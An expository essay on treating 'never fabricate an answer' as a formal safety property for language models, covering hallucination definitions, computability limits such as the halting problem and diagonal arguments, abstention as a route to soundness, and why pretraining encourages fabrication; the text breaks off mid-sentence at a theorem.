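# Hallucination suppression as a safety property: guaranteeing that a model never fabricates answers to undecidable questions

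## What never fabricating an answer means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present a plausible claim as fact when it is false or unsupported. They have invented court cases and articles since their first public releases. Developers have reduced the problem with better training, search tools and output filters. A stronger aim is a system that never invents an answer to any question. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property, meaning that a specified bad event never happens in any run of a system.

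The demand is hardest to meet on undecidable queries, which are questions that a system has no valid way to settle. The right response to most of them is an abstention, a response such as "I don't know" that gives no definite answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried a question of this kind on DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told the model to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

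### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that ends the response. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer first fits the model to a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adjusts it on example conversations and graded answers (post-training). Kalai and colleagues treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and leave its internals aside.

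The model uses this same procedure to produce a date that appeared in ten thousand training documents and an invented date in the right format, and the two look the same to a reader. It also produces "I don't know" this way, when training has made those words probable enough. The random choice of tokens also explains why the model gave three different birthdays for the same man.

Most products add parts around the language model, such as a search tool or a second program that checks drafts and blocks some of them. A requirement about what users receive therefore applies to the whole system, meaning the model and the parts around it.

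### False, unsupported, or both

Researchers use the word hallucination for two faults, falsehood and lack of support. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues also define them by falsehood, but they mention a common alternative definition, text that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A claim is grounded if an identified body of evidence supports it, whether or not the claim is true.

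Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the split to the different tasks researchers were working on. In machine translation, a hallucination was output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, it was any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage happened to be true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word was increasingly used for statements that are wrong about the world. These usages conflict in one of the paper's examples, where a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher might consider it true.

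Hallucinations are also divided into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reported its approval. The definition of an extrinsic hallucination varies more. Kalai and colleagues use the term for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, while Liu and colleagues report an older usage that covers statements the source cannot verify, which may well be true.

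*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) gives a clear example of an answer that is true but not grounded in the supplied evidence. A user asks for the capital of Australia. The system has retrieved documents about the country's population and largest cities, but nothing about its government. The model answers "Canberra", drawing on its training. Whether this is a hallucination depends on the definition. It is one if hallucination means lacking support in the supplied documents. It is not one if hallucination means being false, or lacking support in the training data, where a great many texts name Canberra as the capital.

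Karpowicz gives the opposite case, in which an answer is fully supported by the evidence but false. A document in the evidence wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, and the model repeats this figure for the summit of Everest, where the true value is near 70°C.

Liu and colleagues propose to end the confusion by making three choices explicit: a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines how much of that world the model can access, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and an answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. The scheme is useful for anyone writing a test, but it has a gap for undecidable queries. In one of their examples, a model makes up a capital for Freedonia, the imaginary country of a Marx Brothers film, and adds that two million people live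 there. The capital counts as false because a retrieved document states that there is none. The population is unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination by itself, even though the model made it up. A requirement against invention has to treat an unknown claim, asserted as true, as a failure.

### Fabrication, error and lying

Fabrication is a kind of hallucination in which a system gives a specific answer to a question it had no valid way to settle. In another of Karpowicz's examples, a model has learned that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. Asked for the outcome, it could reply that the talks produced a comprehensive agreement cutting tariffs by 15%, a figure it fabricated. It could also decline to answer, or report the talks and say that it does not know the result. Or it could claim to know nothing about the talks,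 which would be untruthful but not a fabrication.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates factual contradiction, where a statement conflicts with known facts, from factual fabrication, where the model invents something that does not exist or that no available source could verify.

Ordinary errors differ from both because the system had a valid way to reach the answer but made a mistake in following it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it replied 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, and the prompt contained everything needed to find it, but the model miscounted. Misread documents and arithmetic slips are also ordinary errors. Such errors can do as much harm as fabrications, but they call for more accurate computation, whereas a system that would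 otherwise fabricate should decline to answer.

Lying, in the usual sense, means asserting something you believe is false in order to deceive. A model can fabricate a birthday without lying in this sense, because it may have no belief about the real date. Liu and colleagues describe an intermediate case, closer to bluffing in an exam, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned from training to sound confident anyway. An invented date violates the requirement whatever happened inside the model. The requirement doesn't rule out all dishonesty, though, because a system that has the answer but replies "I don't know" deceives its user without fabricating anything.

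### Four kinds of undecidable query

A class of yes-or-no questions is formally undecidable if no single algorithm can answer all of them correctly. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm answers this correctly for every program. The term does not apply to one question taken alone, even if nobody knows the answer. For example, nobody knows whether a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, will ever stop. Goldbach's conjecture holds that there is no such number, but it has been neither proved nor disproved. Still, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers this question correctly, although nobody can yet tell which.

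Independence, by contrast, does apply to single statements. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute it, assuming the axioms are consistent. A plain "yes" or "no" would therefore lack a proof from those axioms. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that a system can still acceptably answer that ZFC neither proves nor disproves the hypothesis. A requirement that forced the system to stay silent would rule out this correct and informative answer.

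Other questions have a definite answer, but no record of it exists or the system cannot reach one. The standard example is an unlisted birthday. The person was born on some day, but reasoning cannot recover the date from documents that never mention it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, includes questions beyond what any human or model could know among those a system should decline because of the query itself.

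A question may also have no answer because it rests on a false premise, and the best response is then a correction. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a battery of tests for human-level AI, includes a question about the context of a 1961 inaugural address in which Winston Churchill supposedly spoke the line about what you can do for your country. The expected reply is that the quotation is not Churchill's. Another question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the expected reply is that he never fought one. Wen and colleagues count refuting the query as a way of expressing abstention, which fits because a correction declines to supply what the user asked for.

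Graders do not always count accepting a false premise as hallucination. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave freely downloadable models a written brief about a place, then asked questions that contained a false premise, for instance that the area was calm and spacious. In Chicago, models that rejected the premise had hallucination rates of at most 2.1%, and models that accepted it had rates between 9% and 16%. In Hanoi, almost every model accepted the premise, but the hallucination rate stayed near zero. There the models could use data from the brief to argue for the false premise, so the scoring recorded the error as a misreading of the brief instead of hallucination.

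The last kind consists of facts that people have recorded but this model did not learn. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007), though the dissertation dates from 2001 and is on public record. If the same model had a working search tool, the question would no longer be undecidable for the system as a whole. Whether a question is undecidable therefore depends on the system and the time, except for formally undecidable classes, which no algorithm can decide. An unrecorded fact and an unlearned one can look identical from the outside, so a tester has to know what the system had access to in order to judge whether it should have abstained.

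### Why "never" is a different kind of demand

Leslie Lamport introduced safety properties to computer science in 1977, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. He distinguished two kinds of claim to prove about a program, that something bad will not happen (safety) and that something good eventually will (liveness). Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the idea precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of permitted runs. A property is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite beginning that contains the bad event and that no continuation can turn into a permitted run.

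"The system never gives a fabricated answer" has this form. A run is an unending series of questions and responses. If the seventh response contains an invented birthday, the run violates the requirement at that point, and later correct answers cannot undo the violation. Whoever writes the requirement must therefore specify when a violation occurs. For example, if a response gives an invented date and withdraws it two sentences later, the requirement must specify whether giving the date is already a violation or whether the finished response must still assert it.

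A limit on the average error rate, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of answers contain a fabrication in the long run, is not a safety property. No finite record can violate it, because enough later answers without fabrications would bring the average back under the limit. It also permits individual fabrications, which the safety property forbids. A service that answers a million questions a day and fabricates one answer in a thousand would stay within the 1% limit while delivering a thousand fabrications daily.

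A program that replies "I don't know" to every question satisfies the safety property because it never fabricates, and Kalai and colleagues observe that it makes no errors at all. The property therefore needs a companion requirement on coverage, the set or share of questions to which the system gives a definite answer. The coverage requirement has to name the questions, since otherwise a system could meet any quota by answering sums such as two plus two. It must also define "definite" to exclude true but useless answers such as "The capital of Australia is a city." A workable pair of demands might be that a system never fabricates on any question about geography, and that it names the correct capital for every country on a published list.

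A system is sound if every definite answer it gives is correct. Soundness is close to the ban on fabrication, but neither implies the other. The Everest answer violates soundness because it is wrong, but it is not a fabrication, since the system had a document to rely on. Correctly guessing an unlisted birthday doesn't violate soundness, but the answer is still a fabrication because the system had no way to know the date.

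A monitor cannot tell from a transcript alone whether an answer is true. The transcript records what the user asked and what the system replied, and perhaps the documents consulted, but the words "born on 15 June" don't show whether the person was born on that date. Karpowicz proves a theorem about what can be checked instead, which is whether an answer stays within what a body of evidence entails. This depends only on the answer and the evidence, not on the truth. The check is mechanical if the answer makes finitely many claims and a procedure exists that decides, for each possible claim, whether the evidence entails it. The second condition is hard to meet for free prose over a large archive and trivial for a lookup in a fixed table. The drawback is that a grounding check accepts the Everest answer, which is false but entailed by the evidence, and rejects Canberra, which is true but not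 entailed.

### Choices in writing the requirement

Test writers disagree about whether a hedge excuses a wrong guess. Under the grading rules of *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take audio input, putting "likely" or "typically" in front of a wrong answer does not excuse it. Liu and colleagues would exclude "X is likely true" from their definition unless the model commits to something testable, such as a probability of 70%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write of confident falsehoods, which suggests that a hedge matters. Vagueness raises the same difficulty. Under the labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a wrong name, date or number is a hallucination, but a wrong statement that is vague is not.

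If the requirement is "never", the stricter reading seems right for specific answers: an invented answer counts as fabricated even if it is hedged. Otherwise a developer could meet the requirement by putting "probably" before every invented date, which would leave the user no better informed. Stated probabilities are different because researchers can test them over many answers, checking whether claims made at 70% are true about 70% of the time. This property is called calibration, but it is a requirement on averages.

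Abstention can also be partial. Wen and colleagues define it as refusal to answer, and their example of partial abstention is "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". They score refusal between 0 and 1, based on how answerable the query is, how confident the model is, and how well the exchange aligns with human values. Whoever writes the requirement must either pick a cut-off on such a scale or forbid partial abstention. Forbidding it is simpler, because a response that names a specific date then counts as an answer, whatever precedes the date.

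Whether a guess that happens to be correct should count as a failure depends on what one wants to protect against. A user who receives the correct birthday by chance isn't harmed on that occasion, but the same process will give the next person a wrong one. Counting lucky guesses as failures targets that process, but it makes the test harder to run, because a grader with an answer key sees only a correct answer. The grader would need to know what evidence the system had, or would have to ask questions to which no true answer was available.

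Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Liu and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if a single claim in it is false. If each claim were right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, an answer with a hundred claims would contain at least one error about 10% of the time. Testers must also decide which claims to count. *MISHAP-Bench* does not penalize a response that rejects the question's false premise and then offers a wrong fact of its own. Under this rule, a model told that Churchill gave an inaugural address in 1961 could reply "No, that was Richard Nixon" and pass, though the reply would fail a requirement of soundness.

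OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should act, takes a position on some of these choices. It lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. The first version, from May 2024, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order puts no answer above every wrong answer, as a ban on fabrication would, but it also puts a confident lucky guess first. The ranking has no weights, so it leaves open how many right answers would justify the risk of one wrong answer, whereas a safety property allows no such trade.

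### Claims of different strength

"This system does not fabricate" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they assert about questions that nobody has tried.

| Claim | What it speaks about | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in a test | The responses that testers collected | An error in the grading |
| A bounded rate on one distribution | The average over questions drawn from a stated source | Too many failures in a large enough sample from that source |
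| No failure on any input in a restricted domain | Every question in the domain, and every response the system can give to it | One failure inside the domain |
| No failure on any input | Every string that anyone could type | One failure anywhere |

A test in which a model fabricates nothing shows only how it handled those questions. Estimating its future fabrication rate from that result requires statistics, and the test questions must be a random sample from the source that will supply future questions. Written requirements currently tend to be modest. For example, *A Definition of AGI* sets its hallucination criterion as a rate below 5% on a single test, SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, with search tools switched off.

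A system can have a very low failure rate and still fail on infinitely many inputs because, as Suzuki and colleagues point out, an infinite set of inputs can have an arbitrarily small probability. Suppose all possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users ask question n with probability 1/2ⁿ. A system that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many inputs, but its failure rate is about one in a million. That is probably good enough if ordinary users draw the questions at random, but an adversary who looks for a question that makes the system fail, such as question 21, will find one at once.

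A claim that covers every input in a restricted domain closes that loophole. For example, a program might hold a table of countries and capitals, accept only questions in a fixed form, print the matching entry, and otherwise decline to answer. Anyone who reads the program can establish that it never names a city that the table does not give. This guarantees that its answers are grounded in the table, but not that the table is correct. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022, so a program using a table from 2020 would now give an answer that matches the table but is false.

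In ordinary speech, "never" suggests the claim about any input whatever, and results in computability theory bear directly on that claim. It needs careful wording because a language model that samples at random can respond to the same question in many ways. DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates on three attempts, and it might have abstained on a fourth. "No failure on this input" therefore has to mean that no response the system could give is a fabrication. Language models usually assign every token a probability above zero, though sometimes a minute one, before one is chosen. With unrestricted sampling, every invented birthday thus remains a possible response to every question about a birthday, and further training only makes it rarer. To exclude it, a developer has to change how the system selects tokens or place something between the model and the user.

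## What computability theory forbids and what abstention restores

Computability theory studies what programs can do given unlimited time and memory. It applies here because a language model, together with its search tools and filters, is a program. Several papers use the theory to argue that hallucination is inevitable, but their central theorems hold for systems that must always give a definite answer. A system that may abstain can avoid false answers on every input, even for a formally undecidable class of questions, but it cannot also answer every question that has a discoverable answer.

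The theorems mostly treat a system as a fixed function from questions to responses, whereas a language model usually picks its tokens at random. Even so, a randomised program cannot guarantee anything that is impossible for every deterministic program. If none of the responses a system could give is a fabrication, a developer can fix the random choices in advance and get a deterministic program that never fabricates either.

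### Forced answers and the halting problem

Suppose a system H takes questions of the form "Does program p stop when it runs on input x?" and always outputs "halts" or "does not halt". Turing's argument produces a question that H gets wrong. It uses H to build a program D, which takes the text of any program p and runs H on the question of whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", D stops. H is therefore wrong about whether D stops when given its own text, because D does the opposite of whatever H outputs.

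The argument's only assumptions about H are that it is a program and that it always finishes. H could be a neural network with a code interpreter attached. D is only slightly longer than H, so anyone who has H's code can write the question down.

H must fail on infinitely many halting questions. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) derive this by contradiction in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. If H failed on only finitely many, a new program could look up the right answers to those in a table and use H for the rest. That program would answer every halting question correctly, which Turing's argument rules out.

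If H can also reply "I don't know", the proof must specify what D does in that case. Suppose D stops. H can then abstain on whether D halts without making an error, but the correct answer is "halts", which anyone could find by running D. A system that always responds and never errs must therefore abstain on at least one question that could be answered by running the program.

### A diagonal argument about learning

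*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies a related method to training. It assumes a function f that gives each input string s exactly one correct output, f(s). A model learns from a stream of strings paired with their correct outputs, and its training may stop after any number of pairs. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many pairs it has seen, its output differs from f(s) for at least one s.

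The proof starts from any family of models that a program can list one after another. One such family contains every program that runs in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing language models. Each model has an untrained version, a version trained on one pair, a version trained on two pairs, and so on. A standard numbering merges all versions of all models into a single list h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. The input strings form a list too, and a table can then show what every version outputs for every string. Here is an invented corner of such a table, with yes-or-no outputs:

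| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| h₁ | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| h₂ | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| h₃ | no | yes | no | **no** |
| f | no | yes | no | yes |

The function f reverses each entry on the diagonal. It differs from h₀ on s₀, from h₁ on s₁, and so on, so every version is wrong at least once. A program can compute f by finding the diagonal entry and printing something else. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of every version from h₀ to hᵢ, which is always possible when outputs can be any text. Then h₅, for example, is wrong about s₅ and every later string.

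The family may contain just one model, so for every model there is some f on which it fails infinitely often. But f depends on the model, and another program computes that f perfectly. If s₀ is the question "What is 2 + 2?" and h₀ correctly outputs 4, f assigns s₀ a different answer. The theorem establishes that no training procedure can learn every computable f from examples alone, but it does not identify a question about the actual world that every model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues extend the conclusion to real models, arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This step is weak, because the real world has one set of facts, and the proof does not show that those facts contradict any given model.

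Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which each input has a set of acceptable outputs. They show that under a single assignment of these sets, every computable model fails on infinitely many inputs. This requires an assignment for which no program can compute acceptable outputs, since such a program would itself be a model that never fails.

Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover models that receive information from other sources, such as a database. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, goes further and calls retrieval an "absolute escape". It models the retrieval system as an oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers even questions that no program can decide. But a real document store is a finite file, so a model that searches it is still a program, and Turing's argument still applies.

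### Whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination

Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any output other than f(s), so "I don't know" is a hallucination unless f(s) is "I don't know". Later in the paper, however, they write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. They add that a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers a question outside its training data, it will hallucinate "in some formal world".

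This weaker claim is true but has little bearing on the requirement. For example, a program that adds numbers might output 55,922 for 48,213 + 7,709, a sum that is not in its training data. Some function f agrees with all the training data and gives this sum another value, but that f is not addition. The program's answer is correct, and the requirement concerns what is true.

The diagonal construction can also give strange results when a model abstains. Wang and colleagues define each diagonal question so that every output is correct except the model's most likely one. If that output is "I don't know", every invented answer counts as correct under their truth function, and only the abstention counts as incorrect. In another of their examples, a user asks a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, and they count silence or refusal as failure to complete the task.

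The assignment in the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues must likewise reject "I don't know" on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise a program that always printed those words would fail on only finitely many. Xu and colleagues state in a corollary that no computable language model can prevent itself from hallucinating. This too depends on counting "I don't know" as a hallucination, since a filter that replaced every output with those words would prevent all false answers. These results limit coverage but leave open whether a program can avoid fabrication.

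### A program that never errs about halting

A simple program can in fact avoid all false answers about halting. It takes a program p, an input x and a budget M, and it follows three steps:

1. Run p on x for at most M steps. If p stops, reply "halts".
2. Otherwise, go through up to M candidate proofs, in a fixed formal system, that p never stops on x. Check each one mechanically, and if one is valid, reply "does not halt".
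3. Otherwise, reply "I don't know".

This checker always finishes. It replies "halts" only after p has stopped, so that reply is correct. Its reply "does not halt" is correct as long as the axioms are consistent. If p did stop, a record of its run would be a proof that it stops, and the axioms would then prove both that p halts and that it does not. Deployed systems that accept only machine-checked proofs use the same idea.

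For example, suppose p counts upwards from 1 and stops when it reaches 0. Running p can't show that it never halts, but a short proof shows that the counter never falls below 1, so with a sufficient budget the checker returns "does not halt". If p instead searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the checker returns "I don't know" unless it finds a counterexample or a proof within its budget.

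For every step budget M, the checker abstains on some programs that stop. Turing's construction, applied to the checker, yields one such program, D, which takes more than M steps to stop. A large enough budget lets the checker answer for D, but the same construction then yields a new program on which it abstains. If a user keeps raising M, the checker will eventually answer "halts" for every program that stops. Some programs that run forever will get no definite answer at any budget, since otherwise a user could decide any halting question by raising M until an answer appeared. No program can calculate in advance how large M must be for a given program, because that calculation would also decide the halting problem.

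### How much a sound system can cover

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks which questions a sound system can be sure to answer. The system is a function F that always finishes and replies Yes, No or Abstain. Number the questions, let A be a set of questions to which the right answer is Yes, and let B be a set to which it is No. A set S separates A from B if it contains all of A and none of B:

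A ⊆ S ⊆ ℕ ∖ B

Two disjoint sets A and B are computably inseparable if no program can decide membership in any set S that contains all of A and none of B. In its simplest case, Imamura's theorem concerns inseparable sets whose members a program can list one by one. For such a pair, no computable F can be sound and also give a definite answer to every question in A and B.

To prove this, let S_F be the set of questions to which F replies Yes. If F is sound and covers A and B, then S_F contains all of A and none of B. Since F always finishes, running it decides membership in S_F, which contradicts the assumption that no program can decide a set separating A from B.

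The provable and the refutable sentences of ordinary arithmetic form such a pair. Imamura takes this result from the logician Raymond Smullyan, and an argument like Turing's shows why it holds. Suppose a program G always finished, and output Yes for every provable sentence and No for every refutable one. Another program, E, could then take a program text p, run G on the sentence "p, when run on its own text, prints 0", and print 1 if G outputs Yes and 0 otherwise. Suppose E is run on its own text. If G outputs Yes, E prints 1, so a record of the run refutes the sentence and G should have output No. If G outputs anything else, E prints 0, so the record proves the sentence and G should have output Yes.

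Every sentence in this example has either a proof or a refutation, and a long enough search would find it. So even if a program that always halts abstains on every independent sentence, it still cannot answer all the others. A program that may run forever can answer them all by searching through all proofs until it finds a proof or a refutation. But on an independent sentence it never replies, and the user cannot tell whether to keep waiting. Imamura also proves that for some harder pairs, even programs that may run forever fail.

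Imamura presents all this as an immediate consequence of classical results and claims no new theorem of computability theory. Imamura also doesn't express the loss as a percentage. A sound system can cover any finite list of settled sentences, and its developers can keep extending the list, but they can never complete it.

The obstacle disappears in some restricted domains. One is Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. It can express, for instance, that every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y. An algorithm decides every sentence of this theory, so a sound system needs no abstentions there, at least in principle. But Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the running time on the hardest sentences of length n grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)), for some constant c above zero. When cn reaches 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ steps. A program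 with a time limit would therefore still have to abstain on some sentences.

### Claiming undecidability and admitting ignorance

A system that cannot settle a question might reply "This is undecidable" instead of "I don't know", but these replies make different claims. "I don't know" describes the system, and in the halting checker it is true whenever the search has ended without a result. If "undecidable" means independent, it asserts that certain axioms neither prove nor refute the statement in question. A model can fabricate that assertion too. It would do so if it told a user that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because nobody has proved that it is.

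The invented result would also imply an answer. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, a finite calculation on some even number would refute it. So if the axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, it has no counterexample and is true. Similarly, if a program stops, a record of its run proves that it stops, so claiming that the axioms cannot settle whether it stops implies that it runs forever.

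A system can safely assert that a sentence is independent when it has checked a proof of independence, such as the one for the continuum hypothesis. But Imamura's theorem implies that no procedure can confirm the independence of every independent sentence. Suppose a program could list all the independent sentences of arithmetic and no others. Given any sentence, one could run this program alongside a search for a proof and a search for a refutation. One of the three would always succeed, because every sentence is provable, refutable or independent. The combined program would therefore always finish, answering all the provable and refutable sentences correctly and abstaining on the rest, which would contradict the theorem. No system could meet a rule that it must identify every independent sentence as independent, but a system can say "I don't know" without proving independence.

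The distinction also matters for ordinary facts. A model could easily make up the claim "No record of her birthday exists," which covers every archive in the world. Searching the documents it was given is enough to establish the narrower claim "I found no birthday in these documents."

### Answering every rephrasing

No program can answer every halting question. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) describes a limit that also affects problems a program can solve. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best plan is two seconds of treatment 2 and none of treatment 1. If the rates are equal, every split of the dose takes the same total time.

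The difficulty comes from how questions describe numbers. Bastounis and colleagues allow a question to describe a number by giving a program that computes it to any desired accuracy. Many programs compute the same number, so the same problem has many phrasings. The researchers say a system reasons consistently if it always responds and, when it is correct on one phrasing of a problem, is correct on every equivalent phrasing. An abstaining system may also reply "I don't know" to some phrasings.

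The paradox appears in a collection with one equal-rates problem and many problems in which the rates differ, sometimes by very little. If every problem has a single fixed phrasing, one program can solve them all. It stores a valid plan for the equal-rates phrasing, and for anything else it computes the rates more and more accurately until it can determine which is larger. Given an unfamiliar phrasing of the equal-rates problem, it would run forever but never give a wrong answer.

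A program that must answer every phrasing cannot wait forever, so it must eventually commit to a plan. In a simplified version of the construction, an adversary who has the program's code writes rate programs that simulate it. These output the digits of equal rates until the simulated program commits, then make the treatment it neglected very slightly faster. The correct plan now uses only that treatment, so the program's answer is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues prove that every program that always answers, whatever its speed and memory, fails on infinitely many phrasings.

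They stress that this does not follow from the halting problem, because these problems are strictly easier. These problems are even easier than recognising which phrasings are equivalent. For instance, one can answer a question that asks for zero times some number without knowing the number.

It is less clear how much the result matters in practice. The theorem measures error by the distance from a correct plan, but in the simplified construction the wrong plan takes almost exactly as long as the best one, so the patient is barely worse off. The failing questions may also be very long. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write one that is at most 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code, if the language is MATLAB. A language model's code includes its parameters, and 100 billion of them at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, far more than fits in a prompt. They add that the question needs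 only the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic, but a neural network has no obvious separate part for this. Shorter failing questions may well exist, though this bound does not guarantee them.

Adding a checker does not remove the limit. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any checker that always finishes will misjudge infinitely many of the system's answers, even if it can consult a correct solution. One correct solution is not enough because a problem may have several, so an answer that differs from the one consulted may still be right. A randomised checker also cannot be right with probability above 1/2 on every input. They conclude that a human-level AI "cannot be 'almost sure'", which is too strong for ordinary use because the theorem rules out a guarantee for every input. A checker could still be right 95% of the time on the questions that users typically ask.

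Abstention restores soundness here too. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system can take a question and a time limit of M minutes and return either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it answers every problem in the collection that has a single solution, and it always abstains on the one that has several. They also prove that the time limit is necessary, because no single program without one can answer exactly the single-solution problems and abstain on the problem with several solutions.

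Their "I don't know" function is the division between the questions such a system eventually answers and those on which it always abstains, and they consider it missing from modern AI. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes this formal function from the abstention developers can build today, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Ravikumar also declines to apply the theorem directly to current models, because they have not been shown to reason consistently in the required sense.

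### Errors with negligible probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that, for every computable model, some assignment of acceptable outputs makes it fail on infinitely many questions, but they deny that this explains the mistakes of actual products. They prove that, for any assignment of acceptable outputs and any source of questions, training can make the total probability of the failing questions as small as one likes. This requires enough training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future questions and always paired with acceptable outputs. The guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of examples.

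Suzuki and colleagues prove this with a deliberately crude procedure, RoteMemorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. As the data grow, the chance that a new question is missing from the table shrinks towards zero. With an alphabet of 27 symbols and questions of up to 50 characters, their bound comes to more than 10⁷³ examples. They do not suggest that real models need this much, because their proof assumes nothing about the structure of language. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

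They also compare such errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept a negligible risk of losing information, and they concede that the acceptable risk depends on the application. A safety property forbids even a single fabrication, so a negligible risk is not enough to satisfy it. A low error rate can also rise when a system gains new users, because questions that were once rare can become common.

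RoteMemorizer satisfies the safety property, provided its stored answers are correct and an empty reply counts as an abstention. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as a hallucination wherever it is not an acceptable output, so every error in their bound is a failure to answer. More training data lets the program answer more questions, but does not reduce fabrication, because the program never fabricates answers.

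## Why learning from text leads to fabrication

A program like RoteMemorizer, which only repeats stored answers, cannot write a new sentence. Developers want language models to generalise, so in pretraining they fit the model to the distribution of text, meaning how probable each document or reply is. Fitting this distribution makes a model more likely to fabricate, even when every training example is true. The effect is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Later training can counteract it, but the model then fits the text less well.

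### Good predictions make bad assertions

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss. Each training text x adds −log p̂(x) to the loss, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. This penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that predicts well assigns some probability to every text that might plausibly appear.

When a text is about to give the birthday of a woman who does not appear in the training data, the best prediction gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. A system that writes by sampling from this prediction will state a wrong date 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a model made up whole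 sentences like this one, nearly all of them would be false.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text badly. Kalai and colleagues give another example, a model that recites a random training document, which makes no errors if the training data are true. Both models assign zero probability to most new text. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would also make no errors, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data.

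### Every generator is also a classifier

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing two tasks, generating a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. The simplest version has no prompts and divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p assigns probability only to valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

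The judging task presents one text at a time. Half the time the text comes from p, and the right label is "valid". Half the time it is a random member of E, and the right label is "error". Any language model can do this task by a simple rule, which labels x "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and "error" otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of texts that this rule mislabels (iiv stands for "is it valid"). The theorem is

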